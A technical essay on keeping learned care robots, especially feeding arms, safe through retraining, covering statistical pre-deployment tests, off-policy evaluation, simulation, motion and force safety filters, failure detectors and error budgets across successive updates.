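The split matters because a candidate chosen for its results on some data will usually look better on that data than it really is. Suppose a maker trains 20 unsafe candidates, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. If it tests all 20 and keeps whichever passes, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. Testing a single candidate on fresh data keeps the chance at 5 per cent.

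For a policy that makes a series of decisions, Thomas and colleagues compare the candidate with the policy already in use. The user labels past records as good or bad, and g is the increase in bad outcomes that the candidate would cause. A carer could label a feeding arm's records by marking the mouthfuls at which the person coughed or flinched.

The main example was a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The policy calculated how much insulin the person should inject before a meal, and the undesirable outcome was low blood sugar, which can be fatal. In 200 repetitions, the Seldonian algorithm never made low blood sugar more common. A standard learning algorithm often did, although its objective penalised low blood sugar too. The Seldonian algorithm could improve on the original policy after one to five months of data.

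This is a good sign for personal adaptation, because the software evaluated each change using one individual's data. But blood sugar is easier to learn from than rare accidents, since every simulated day produced a graded measurement. The researchers present the experiment as a proof of principle. They call the algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" because its statistics rely on an approximation, which makes its guarantee approximate too.

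Cautious tests reject many good policies. Suppose the limit is one hard contact in 100 approaches, and the maker holds back 299 approaches for the test and allows no hard contacts. A candidate policy that makes one in 1,000, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26 per cent chance of failing.

Requiring the new policy to be no worse than the old one is stricter still. If the two are equally safe and δ is 5 per cent, the software would reject the new one about 19 times in 20, because the cautious estimate would not rule out that it is worse. A maker that only wants a faster arm without extra risk would have to allow a small margin within which the new policy could be less safe.

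A guarantee that the new policy is "no worse than before" is also weak if the old policy no longer suits the person, because a result of "No Solution Found" leaves the old policy running. The robot then needs a fixed limit on harm and another way to help, such as handing the meal over to a carer.

The guarantee applies to the procedure and does not ensure that any particular policy is safe. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) describes "a policy is safe" as a statement about our belief given the data. With δ at 5 per cent, the procedure may still release a harmful policy in up to one run in 20, and the chance of releasing at least one grows with repeated updates.

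### Learning from meals served by the old policy

The insulin algorithm estimated the results of each new policy from data recorded under the old one, so it did not need to try each new policy on the person. This method, known as *off-policy evaluation*, is attractive for care robots because the records show how this particular person reacts.

The usual technique, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would choose more often. The weight is

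w = probability of the action under the new policy / probability under the old policy

Suppose a feeding arm has made 1,000 approaches, 90 per cent of them at slow speed and 10 per cent at medium speed. The new policy would choose each speed half the time.

| Approach | Recorded | Coughs | Weight | Weighted coughs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 900 | 9 | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 | 5 |
| Medium | 100 | 3 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 15 |
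| Total | 1,000 | 12 | | 20 |

The person coughed at 1.2 per cent of mouthfuls under the old policy, and the estimate for the new one is 2 per cent. This estimate did not require anyone to eat a meal with the new policy. But three coughs account for most of it, and with only two of those three it would have been 1.5 per cent.

The estimate gets worse when the robot makes many decisions in a row, because the software multiplies their weights. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to make each of 20 choices, the whole approach gets a weight of about 38. A few recordings can then dominate the result. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) notes that these extreme weights make confidence limits hard to estimate.

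If the old policy never moved fast, weighting its records cannot show what happens when the new policy does. If the new policy always uses a fast approach, it would never have chosen any of the recorded slow ones, so every weight is zero. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) describes this problem for policies that always choose the same action in the same situation. It recommends using a learned model of the task instead, but if that model is trained only on slow approaches, its predictions for fast ones are still guesses.

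When all the weights are zero, the software's estimate is zero whatever it counts. It rejects the fast policy if it counts successful mouthfuls, but the policy looks perfect if it counts coughs. A maker should therefore score safe outcomes as 1 and harmful ones as 0, and have the software reject any policy whose actions are missing from the records.

*Doubly robust* estimation combines importance sampling with a learned model to reduce the influence of a few heavily weighted recordings. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) tested it on Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The software replaced the existing policy only if a cautious estimate showed that a candidate was better. Doubly robust estimation led to larger improvements than importance sampling alone, mainly because with importance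 sampling the software could not accept a policy that differed much from the old one.

A maker could instead collect the missing data by having the robot occasionally approach a little faster. Small variations may be reasonable with a carer present if the person can say "too fast" and turn away, but if they can't, the maker would be experimenting on someone who has no way to stop the robot. Importance sampling also requires a record of how likely the robot was to choose each action. If a carer was steering the arm, those probabilities are unknown and the method doesn't work.

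### What simulation can predict

A simulator can try the fast approach thousands of times without touching anyone. The difficulty is knowing how far to trust it.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measured the error and corrected for it. Their method, SureSim, runs some trials both in reality and in simulation, then many more in simulation alone. In its simplest form, the estimate is

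average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired trials

For example, if the additional simulated approaches average 0.95 and real approaches score 0.06 lower than their simulated counterparts, the estimate is 0.89. The method also calculates a confidence interval that accounts for both sets of trials.

The researchers tested it with a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. In one experiment, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. With 60 paired tests and 700 additional simulated ones, the interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.160. Without simulation, they would have needed more than 80 real tests to get the same precision.

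The improvement is useful but modest. An interval of 16 percentage points is far too wide to rule out rare harm, and more simulation would not have narrowed it much, because the 60 real tests limited how well the researchers could measure the simulator's error.

Another experiment used a different network and four starting positions for the objects. The correlation was 0.59, and simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by about 20 per cent. When the researchers left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and simulation no longer reduced the number of real trials. The simulator could distinguish hard positions from easy ones, but it could not predict the smaller differences among the easy ones. This is discouraging for care robots, because a robot on sale should already handle the easy cases, and its remaining failures are likely to have subtle causes.

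*World models* are learned simulators that predict, often as video, what would happen if the robot made a certain movement. Nguyen and colleagues propose that a robot use one to check every update before accepting it, with people overseeing the process. World models are quicker to set up than ordinary simulators because nobody has to build each scene by hand. But Badithela and colleagues warn that world models can predict events that would not happen and still do not reproduce real physics reliably. A world model trained on a robot's own slow meals would have the same gap as the records.

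The safest use of simulation is to decide which policies to test in real trials. With AnyRank, for example, an evaluator can use simulated results to plan the real trials. A bad simulator may cause some of those trials to be wasted, but it does not weaken the guarantee on the final ranking. A maker could also reject any policy that behaves dangerously in simulation, though this would eliminate some good policies too.

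### ROBOGATE's limits applied to a meal

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) describes a simulated test that a robot policy must pass before use. The system, from the South Korean company AgentAI, is for industrial robots that pick up objects and put them down. A policy must meet five limits at once. If the limits were applied to a person who eats 90 mouthfuls a day, they would allow the following:

| What ROBOGATE measures | Limit | What it could mean for feeding |
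|---|---|---|
| Successful grasps | At least 92% | About 7 failures a day |
| Dropped objects | At most 3% | Nearly 3 dropped bites a day |
| Collisions | None during the test | After 68 clean runs, still up to about 4 a day |
| Missed grasps | At most 1.2 times the baseline | 20% more missed bites than before |
| Average time | At most 1.1 times the baseline | A 30-minute meal takes up to 33 minutes |

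A feeding robot needs a separate limit for each kind of failure, with the strictest limits for the last few centimetres before the mouth. The 92 per cent limit, which is about the rate at which Cornell's arm got bites to the mouth in its home trial, would be tolerable if the fork simply picked up no food each time it failed, but the arm would be unusable if even one of the seven daily failures involved the fork hitting a tooth.

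The test for learned policies allows no collisions, but it has only 68 scenarios. By the arithmetic above, 68 runs without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of up to 4.3 per cent. ROBOGATE also counts any contact between the robot and an object other than its target as a collision. In feeding, contact with the person is part of the task, so the maker would have to distinguish a fork resting on the tongue from one pressing on the gum.

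The time limit prevents the robot from getting too slow, but a feeding robot can also be too fast. A policy that halved the time between mouthfuls would meet the limit but could be dangerous for someone who needs 40 seconds to swallow.

Kim reports that GR00T N1.6, a general-purpose robot model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, succeeded in 97.65 per cent of tests in one simulator after further training, but in none of ROBOGATE's 68 scenarios, which use a different simulator. Six other learned models also scored zero, while a conventional scripted program succeeded every time.

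Kim attributes the gap to differences between the simulators and concludes that a good benchmark score does not show that a robot is ready for use. The conclusion is sound, but the experiment does not isolate the cause, because the two tests also differed in their objects, table layouts and cameras. The scripted program probably did not rely on camera images, so its success does not rule out a fault in how the simulator passed images to the learned models. Such a fault is worth checking for because all seven models scored exactly zero, even on the ordinary scenarios.

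ROBOGATE also produces an overall score out of 100. GR00T scored 49 without picking up any objects, because it got credit for avoiding collisions and finishing quickly. This is a good reason to require a policy to meet every limit separately, as ROBOGATE does for a pass, and to ignore the overall score.

The method's main strength is its search for weak spots. Kim ran 20,000 simulated attempts across conditions such as friction, weight and object size, then 10,000 more in conditions where the robot had succeeded 30 to 70 per cent of the time. The whole search took less than 14 hours on one workstation. A maker could run the same search overnight for head angles, mouth openings and types of food, to find where a retrained arm begins to fail. Kim has not yet checked the predicted weak spots on a real robot, but plans 500 trials to do so.

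### A safe average and an unusual body

All these statistical guarantees assume that the test conditions are a fair sample of the conditions in which the robot will work. Even if they are, the usual result is an average over people and situations, but a care recipient needs to know how the robot will behave with them.

Suppose 1,000 people use the same feeding arm. For 999 of them, it fails once in 2,000 mouthfuls. The remaining person has an unusual jaw movement that the new network misreads, and the arm fails at every second mouthful. The average failure rate is 0.9995 per 1,000 mouthfuls, so the claim that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000 is true. A trial with 300 of these people, chosen at random, would have a 70% chance of leaving out the person in danger.

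The maker needs to test more people to find those with unusual bodies. More mouthfuls from the same participants would not help, because an arm that suits someone's jaw at breakfast will probably suit it at dinner too. By the same calculation as before, 299 different users would have to use the arm without a problem to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is unsuitable for fewer than 1 in 100. The Obi trial described earlier had no adverse events among 15 people, which on its own is consistent with problems for up to 18 per cent of similar users.

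One remedy is to set a separate limit for each group. Thomas and colleagues tested this on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, a gap of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian method kept the gap within 0.05 points, with about 95 per cent confidence. A maker could similarly require a retrained arm to meet separate safety conditions for people with a tracheostomy, people with spasms and people who cannot turn their heads.

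Each group then needs enough data of its own, and many care recipients belong to several groups. Someone with a tracheostomy, spasms and little head movement may be the only such person among the maker's customers. With so little data, the Seldonian test would normally report "No Solution Found", and that person would keep the old policy while everyone else got the new one. This result accurately reflects the lack of data, but the people whose needs differ most from the average wait longest for an improvement.

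The alternative is to gather evidence from that one person, which takes 33 days at 90 mouthfuls a day for a limit of 1 in 1,000. The person would be eating with the new policy during that time, so this would not be a pre-execution check. The maker could start with soft food and a carer beside the robot, and add a monitor that detects failures as they develop, like those in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026). But a person with a progressive disease may change physically within those 33 days, which would make the earliest data out of date.

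## Limits on motion that hold whatever the robot has learned

Testing a feeding robot's retrained policy long enough to rule out a rare failure can take months of meals. Another approach is to let the policy change but put a fixed component, called a *safety filter*, between it and the motors. The filter corrects or blocks the policy's commands while the robot moves. If the policy commands the arm to move the fork towards someone's face too fast, the filter slows the arm, whatever caused the command.

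A filter has to check what an action could lead to, because an action that breaks no rule now can make later harm unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the basic problem of safe control. For example, a fork moving fast 10 centimetres from a face has not touched anyone, but the arm may already be unable to stop in time.

### Backup controllers, shields and barriers

Some filters, such as the *Simplex architecture*, monitor a complex controller that nobody has proved safe and switch to a simple, trusted one when necessary. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed this design for testing new controllers and updating them on running systems, so it suits robots that change after delivery. In a feeding arm, the complex controller would be the retrained network, and the trusted one might only retract the fork along a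 tested path.

In *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the monitor predicts whether the machine would stay safe if the complex controller acted for one more control cycle and the trusted controller then took over. If so, the complex controller keeps control for that cycle.

Engineers normally have to prove in advance that the trusted controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks while the machine runs. In one of its case studies, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. A care robot also needs a backup that is safe for the person, and retracting or stopping is not always safe.

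A *shield* blocks certain actions under certain conditions and substitutes a permitted one. For example, it might stop a wheeled robot from driving forward when something is within 30 centimetres. Shields work well when the robot chooses from a short list of actions.

A *control barrier function* measures how much room is left before the robot breaks a limit. The filter uses it to find the command closest to the policy's that does not approach the limit too quickly. If a policy moves a fork toward the user too fast, a Simplex monitor might retract the arm and a shield might make it wait. A barrier would only slow the arm down, so it interrupts the meal least.

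### How fast a fork may approach a face

Let d be the distance from the fork to the face and m the minimum distance allowed. The room left is h = d − m, and the limit holds as long as h is zero or more. The barrier rule lets h shrink, but ever more slowly as it gets smaller:

dh/dt ≥ −a · h

The designer chooses a, a positive number. A larger a lets the arm approach faster and brake later.

If the fork approaches at speed v and the head moves towards it at speed s, the room shrinks at v + s. Putting −(v + s) in place of dh/dt gives the speed limit:

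v ≤ a(d − m) − s

Suppose the fork is 0.20 metres from the face, the minimum is 0.05 metres and a is 1 per second. If the head is still, the fork may approach at up to 0.15 metres per second. The limit falls as the fork gets closer or the head moves forward:

| Distance from the face | Limit with a still head | Limit with the head moving forward at 10 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 15 cm/s | 5 cm/s |
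| 15 cm | 10 cm/s | Stop |
| 10 cm | 5 cm/s | Retreat at 5 cm/s |
| 5 cm | Stop | Retreat at 10 cm/s |

If the policy always commands more speed than the filter allows, the fork moves at the filter's limit. If it starts with 15 centimetres of room, it has 5.5 left after one second and 2 after two. As long as the head stays still, the room never quite reaches zero.

If a spasm throws the head forward at 0.5 metres per second when the fork is 20 centimetres away, the limit becomes 0.15 − 0.5 = −0.35. The arm must then retreat at 0.35 metres per second or faster to guarantee that the fork stays clear of the face. If the arm could retreat at only 0.12 metres per second, the top approach speed of the University of Washington's feeding robot, the fork would reach the face in about half a second unless the spasm ended sooner.

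The rule describes smooth motion, but a real controller acts in time steps. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simple motion model that the rule carries over to time steps with an error that shrinks as the steps get shorter. The paper describes steps of a hundredth of a second or less as typical in robot simulations.

### Why the limit survives retraining

The speed limit depends on the distance, the head's speed and two numbers the designer chooses. How the policy arrived at its command does not affect the limit, so the same proof applies even if a maker replaces the whole network. *S3A* (2012) describes a stronger guarantee for Simplex that holds even if malware has infected the complex controller.

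This works only if nobody changes the filter along with the policy. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping hard safety rules out of reach of the robot's own updates. The guarantee also depends on several facts about the robot and the person:

- **Sensing.** The software has to know where the face is. On the Georgia Tech feeding robot, the utensil and the arm holding it could hide the face from the camera, so Park and colleagues raised the camera during feeding. If the software keeps using an old position, it calculates the limit for a head that has since moved.
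- **The motion model.** Suppose a carer fits a fork 10 centimetres longer without updating the software. When the software calculates that the tip is 10 centimetres away, it is already touching the face.
- **Reaction time.** In the spasm example, the fork and the head approach each other at 0.65 metres per second until the arm responds. A delay of a tenth of a second uses up 6.5 of the 15 centimetres of room.
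- **Actuator strength.** An arm that can change its speed by 2 metres per second every second needs a quarter of a second to go from approaching at 0.15 to retreating at 0.35. By then the fork is only 10 centimetres from the face. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) covers versions of the rule for machines with limited actuators.
- **A limit that describes the real harm.** Keeping a fork 5 centimetres from the face does nothing to prevent choking.

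The filter must also keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the monitor and the trusted controller run correctly in every control cycle.

### When the robot has to touch the person

A feeding robot that always stayed 5 centimetres from the face could not feed someone who cannot lean forward. Setting the minimum distance to zero would not help, because the speed limit would also fall to zero as the fork reached the lips. Feeding therefore requires a limit on force instead of the distance rule.

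The right limit depends on the task, even for the same robot and the same part of the body. In *Multidimensional Capacitive Sensing for Robot-Assisted Dressing and Bathing* (2019), a PR2 robot followed a person's limb. It kept its gripper 5 centimetres above the limb when dressing the person, but moved close enough for a wet washcloth to touch the skin when bathing them. In both tasks it stopped if the measured force exceeded 10 newtons.

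The only safety condition for dressing in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (2023) is that the force of the garment on the body must stay below a threshold at every moment. The robot estimates this force at its gripper, but the gripper reading doesn't show how hard the cloth is twisting the shoulder. The method also assumes that the person holds their arm still, which someone with a tremor couldn't do.

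The barrier rule can also limit force. Let F be the force of a fork on the mouth, F_max the limit and k the stiffness of the contact, meaning how much the force rises for each metre of compression. The room left is now F_max − F, and the same steps as before give

v ≤ a(F_max − F) / k − s

Suppose the force limit is 4 newtons, the current force is 1 newton and the stiffness is, for illustration, 1,000 newtons per metre. If *a* is 1 per second and the head is still, the fork may press forward at no more than 3 millimetres per second. The safe speed is lower if the fork meets a tooth, which is much stiffer than a tongue, so the software has to identify what the fork is touching.

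In a spasm, a head moving at 0.5 metres per second would raise the force from 1 to 4 newtons in 6 milliseconds, and no ordinary robot arm can reverse that quickly. With a softer utensil that cut the stiffness to a tenth, the same rise would take 60 milliseconds, so the softness of the fork matters more here than the quality of the software.

*Design of a Breakaway Utensil Attachment for Enhanced Safety in Robot-Assisted Feeding* (2025) similarly argues for mechanical protection, because inaccurate sensors, slow computation and unforeseen faults all limit what software can prevent. The bite-transfer study *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* (2021) combined software control that responds to force with a holder designed to break away when the force is too great. The holder never had to break away during the experiment. But the researchers could not recruit people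 with motor impairments because of the pandemic, so the study provides little evidence about spasms.

### Dangers that distance and force do not measure

A filter that limits only distance, speed and force would not stop a robot from serving peanuts to someone with a peanut allergy, handing over the wrong tablets, or serving soup that is too hot.

Simple rules can guard against some of these dangers. If a person needs 40 seconds between mouthfuls, a shield could keep the arm away until 40 seconds after the last bite. It could also block a medicine delivery unless the code on the packet matches the prescription. These rules still hold after retraining, provided that the policy cannot change the clock or the code reader. But a timer can't detect whether the person has swallowed, and the code check doesn't work for items without a code, such as a bowl of stew.

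*Human-AI Safety* proposes extending filters to what an AI system tells people. For example, a filter would make an AI assistant specify a microwave-safe bowl before someone follows its instructions. Such a filter would require a model of what the person is likely to do next, which is much harder to check than a robot's distance from someone's face.

### A small checked network beside a large one

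*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, June 2026) describes a way to build part of the protection into the policy itself. The system, FEARL, divides the policy into two networks. A large network interprets images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers to a small one. The small network uses those numbers, along with readings from simple sensors such as laser distance measurements, to choose the robot's action.

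The small network has only two layers of 32 units, so software can analyse it in a way that is impossible for the large one. Before deployment, the software searches for regions of inputs in which the small network never chooses a forbidden action, whatever list of numbers the large network could send. A shield checks the robot's actions only outside these regions.

This is useful for a robot that keeps changing, because the maker could retrain the large network and the certificate would still hold. It already covers anything that network can send. Retraining the small network would require repeating the analysis, which took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes in the simulated experiments.

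| Navigation task | Reached the goal, without and with the shield | Broke a safety rule, without and with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors, custom large network | 73.1% and 71.3% | 1.3% and 0% |
| Indoors, ready-made robot model | 80.1% and 68.2% | 2.7% and 0% |
| Outdoors, four-legged robot | 89.6% and 87.2% | 1.6% and 0% |
| Indoors, real Stretch 2 | 61.1% and 61.1% | 27.8% and 0% |

The first three results come from simulation. The last comes from an earlier model of the robot in the Marquis home. It is the most impressive, because the robot had no collisions with the shield and its success rate did not fall. But the trial had only 18 runs with the shield, and 18 runs without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of up to 15 per cent.

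The certificate is also statistical. In simulation, the researchers aimed for 99.99 per cent confidence that at most 0.5 per cent of the certified region was wrongly certified. That share weights every input equally, but a robot encounters some inputs far more often than others. If the wrongly certified inputs were common beside a wheelchair, a robot working there could act unsafely on much more than 0.5 per cent of the inputs it encountered. Corsi and colleagues' guarantee allows for this by including a figure for how concentrated the robot's behaviour is.

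The certificate does not account for anything the sensors miss. In the simulated indoor task, the robot measured distance along 11 rays across a half-circle in front of it. If the rays are evenly spaced, neighbouring ones are about 31 centimetres apart at a distance of one metre, so a walking stick could stand between them undetected. Corsi and colleagues also acknowledge that FEARL does not cover rules that depend on understanding a scene, such as not leaving a glass near the edge of a table.

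### When the filter stops the robot from helping

The main objection to strict filters is that they can make a robot useless. In the FEARL experiment, for example, the shield changed only about 1 per cent of the ready-made model's actions and prevented violations in 2.7 per cent of runs, but the model's success rate fell by 12 percentage points.

Planning for the fastest possible movement makes this much worse. *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Busellato, Cunico and colleagues, 2025) reports hand movements averaging 0.17 metres per second, with a maximum of 7.4. Hands are usually faster than heads, and the maximum may be a tracking error. But if the fork rule always assumed that the head might come forward at 7.4 metres per second, the arm could not come closer than about 7.5 metres. Even if the rule assumed the average speed, the arm would have to back away slightly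 at 20 centimetres.

A filter can also put the robot in a position that the policy cannot handle. *Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) studied this with policies that can generate several different movements for the same situation. In one simulation, a filter kept a small drone out of a forbidden zone every time, but its corrections crashed the drone in 56 per cent of flights. In another, a filter limited a humanoid robot's effort by weakening its movements, and the robot fell in 74 per cent of runs. A care robot could fail in the same way if a filter weakened its grip while someone was leaning on it.

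Their method, CAST, avoids most corrections by choosing among the policy's own proposals:

1. The policy proposes several short movements, usually eight.
2. The software rejects any that might break the limit, allowing for errors in its predictions of the robot and the obstacle.
3. A learned scoring network picks the remaining movement most likely to complete the task.
4. If none remains, the software falls back on an ordinary filter or a backup movement.

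The safety check comes before scoring, so a bad score cannot make an accepted movement unsafe. In a simulated task with a can and five kinds of new restriction, the unfiltered policy broke the restriction in up to 73.5 per cent of runs. An ordinary filter reduced this to at most 2.5 per cent, and 37 to 61 per cent of runs completed the task without breaking the restriction. CAST reduced violations to at most 0.5 per cent and raised the share of these successful runs to between 70 and 89 per cent.

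A safe movement can still lead to a dead end. When a forbidden zone blocked one of two routes, CAST left a simulated vehicle stranded in 15 per cent of runs. A version that also estimated whether the policy would have safe options later reduced this to 0.4 per cent. However, it took 10 to 50 times as long to make each decision, which might be too slow for a feeding arm when the user has a spasm.

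The safety proof does not depend on the policy, so it would still hold after the policy is retrained, although the scoring network might need retraining too. The proof assumes that prediction errors stay within the stated margins. Moroncelli and Roveda show how to set the margin for a moving obstacle from past recordings, but only if the obstacle does not react to the robot. A pedestrian crossing a room may not react, but a person being fed opens their mouth, leans in or flinches as the fork approaches.

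The proof also does not cover collisions in which an obstacle hits the robot after it has stopped. In a simulation with a crossing pedestrian, all 50 collisions in one set of runs happened this way. It may be acceptable to exclude such collisions from a factory robot's responsibility, but a head jerking into a stationary fork is one of the main hazards of a feeding robot.

### Margins that follow uncertainty

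One reply to the objection is that a filter doesn't always have to assume the worst. Busellato and colleagues trained a network to predict where a person's hand will be over the next second and how uncertain that prediction is. Their filter increases the robot's minimum distance from the hand as the prediction becomes more uncertain, at most doubling it.

For the fork, the minimum distance would vary between 5 and 10 centimetres. From 20 centimetres away, the arm could approach at 15 centimetres per second if the person is sitting still, and at 10 if their movements are hard to predict. Either person would still get their food, which they would not under the worst-case rule.

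The researchers tested the method with a robot arm working near a wooden hand, which another robot moved at up to 1 metre per second, and then in three runs with a person. They report far fewer and smaller breaches of the safety distance than with earlier barrier methods. Some breaches remained, partly because the software is allowed to break the limit slightly, at a penalty, when it cannot satisfy all its requirements at once. This keeps the robot moving, but the limit is no longer a strict guarantee.

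The method also depends on accurate estimates of uncertainty. Predictions of position one second ahead were off by 7.3 centimetres on average, more than the minimum distance in the fork example. The network's 90 per cent ranges were accurate, containing the true position 90.7 per cent of the time. But its 99 per cent ranges contained it only 97.6 per cent of the time, so large surprises were more than twice as common as predicted. A spasm is one such surprise, and it may come when a person has been sitting still and the filter has reduced its margin.

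Varying the margin is still better than a worst-case rule that prevents feeding. For someone who has spasms, a clinician could set a higher minimum margin that the software may increase but never reduce.

Designers can also compare filters by how often they interfere. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three families of filter that rely on a backup controller, using the set of conditions in which each leaves the policy's command unchanged. If two filters offer the same guarantee, the one with the larger set is likely to interrupt fewer meals.

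### Training a policy with the filter

Another way to reduce interruptions is to train the policy to stay within the limit, so that it rarely needs correcting. Yang and colleagues did this in simulation by filtering the policy's actions during training and penalising it whenever the filter had to correct one. They then tested the policies in 1,000 new environments with obstacles.

| How the policy was trained | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
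|---|---|---|
| With the filter and the penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| With the filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| With neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

A policy trained only with the filter learned to rely on it, and without the filter it did worse than a policy that had never had one. Switching off a care robot's filter for maintenance could therefore make the robot more dangerous than if it had never had one.

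Yang and colleagues present the first policy as a way to do without a filter, because noisy sensors and limited computing power make filters hard to run on a humanoid. A real Unitree G1 humanoid trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. For a care robot, though, removing the filter would give up its main advantage, because retraining can erase caution that exists only in the network's weights. It would be better to train the policy with the penalty and keep the filter on.

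### Alarms for failures in progress

A robot can fail without breaking any limit its designers set. It may hesitate, repeat an action, or put a cup in the wrong place with no sign of uncertainty. Run-time failure detectors look for signs of such failures and can stop the robot or call a carer.

Agia describes Sentinel, a detector that looks for two kinds of failure, inconsistent planning and lack of progress. Many learned policies plan a short sequence of movements, begin it, then plan again, so successive plans overlap. Sentinel measures how much the overlapping parts differ and adds up the differences over the task. Sentinel raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold based on successful runs. To detect lack of progress, it uses a separate AI model that can interpret video.

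In 20 real runs of a robot pushing a chair, the combined detector caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm. It took 9.6 seconds on average to raise the alarm, which might be soon enough to stop a robot from taking a cup to the wrong room but is far too late when a robot is holding a fork near someone's face.

The threshold limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the detector will catch failures. For that, the researchers would also have needed examples of failure. Even within the limit, false alarms can be a nuisance. At a permitted rate of 5 per cent per mouthful, a person who eats 90 mouthfuls a day could have four or five daily.

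Detectors also depend on the policy more than filters do. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to predict failure from a robot policy's internal activity. They calibrated its alarms on runs with extra clutter and reworded instructions, to better match real use. This improved on an earlier detector, but the results on a real robot were uneven. On one policy, the average F1 score was 0.81, slightly better than the 0.77 from always predicting failure. On another, it was 0.54, well below the 0.73 from the same baseline.

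A detector that relies on the policy's internal activity requires the policy to stay fixed, because retraining can change that activity. After each update, the maker would have to collect new successful and failed runs and retrain the detector. Until then, its alarms could be wrong just when the new policy is least familiar, while a distance or force limit would work as before.

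## Keeping a robot safe through many successive changes

A care robot that is updated once a month receives 60 updates in five years, not counting the settings that a carer adjusts at home. A filter between the policy and the motors can keep enforcing a speed limit through all of these changes. But much of the robot's safety depends on abilities that no filter covers, such as reacting when the person coughs. These abilities can get worse even if every update passes its own check.

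### How acceptable changes add up

Most checks allow a new version to be slightly worse than the old one, because showing that it is no worse at all would take a very long test. Suppose a maker accepts any update to a feeding arm that raises the rate of painful contacts by no more than 10 per cent over the previous version. If twelve updates each raise the rate by the full 10 per cent, it will be about 3.1 times as high as at the start (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1), even though every update was within the limit.

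Drug researchers call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied it in simulated diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure of accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and raised another by 1.25, with the two measures swapping places each time. Every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so 20 would lower them by 12.5. A rule that compared each update only with the last approved version, and allowed it to be up to 5 points worse, consistently let the software deteriorate.

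Feng and colleagues compare each update with all the versions approved so far. If the test results are correct, the robot never falls more than one margin below its best approved version. Comparing each update only with the original version would stop the decline at one margin below that version, but the robot could still lose every improvement made since.

Changes can also interact. Suppose a feeding arm travels the last 20 centimetres to a person's mouth at 12 centimetres per second, which takes 1.7 seconds. The maker installs a more accurate cough detector that needs 1.2 seconds instead of 0.6, and tests it at this speed. A carer then raises the speed to 18 centimetres per second, which was safe with the old detector. The approach now takes 1.1 seconds, so the fork reaches the mouth before the robot detects the cough. Nguyen and colleagues similarly warn that updates can destabilise a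 robot even when each is acceptable alone. The last check before use should therefore test the exact combination of changes that the person will get.

The robot's body wears even when its software doesn't change. A joint that has worked loose moves the fork tip differently from the joint in the maker's tests, and a simulation that still models the joint as new will pass motions that the real arm cannot perform accurately.

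### An error budget for the whole series

A test that passes an unsafe update only 5 per cent of the time may be strict enough for one update, but the chance of passing an unsafe one grows over a series of updates, just as it does when a maker tests many candidates at once. If 20 unsafe updates are tested over the years and the tests are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes.

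One remedy is to fix the total error for the robot's lifetime and divide it among the updates. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, do this for software that modifies itself. If the total is D, the test of update k may have an error of at most

D / (k(k + 1))

This fraction equals D/k − D/(k + 1), so the middle terms cancel when the shares are added. The first K shares total D − D/(K + 1), which is always less than D. If D is 5 per cent, the chance of ever accepting a bad update stays below 5 per cent, however many updates the maker proposes. Wu and colleagues define a bad update as one that fails to improve a chosen score, but the same calculation works for any valid safety test.

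However, later updates need more trials. The table applies the budget to a feeding arm that must complete all its trials without a failure to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 approaches.

| Update | Share of the 5% | Trials needed | Time on a mannequin, at 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 3,688 | 20 hours |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 4,786 | 27 hours |
| 10th | 0.045% | 7,693 | 43 hours |
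| 20th | 0.012% | 9,032 | 50 hours |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 12,210 | 68 hours |

A one-off test at 5 per cent needs 2,995 trials, and the twentieth update needs about three times as many. Good updates are also more likely to fail the longer test. An arm that fails once in 10,000 approaches, a tenth of the limit, has a 74 per cent chance of passing the one-off test but only 41 per cent for the twentieth. A maker that knows it will release exactly 20 updates could divide the 5 per cent equally and test each at 0.25 per cent, which takes 5,989 trials every time.

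If the maker can't run more trials, useful changes become much less likely to pass as the error level tightens. Wu and colleagues calculated that a test limited to 512 observations would accept a modest but real improvement 28.7 per cent of the time at an error level of 5 per cent, but only 4.6 per cent of the time at the stricter level used for the tenth update.

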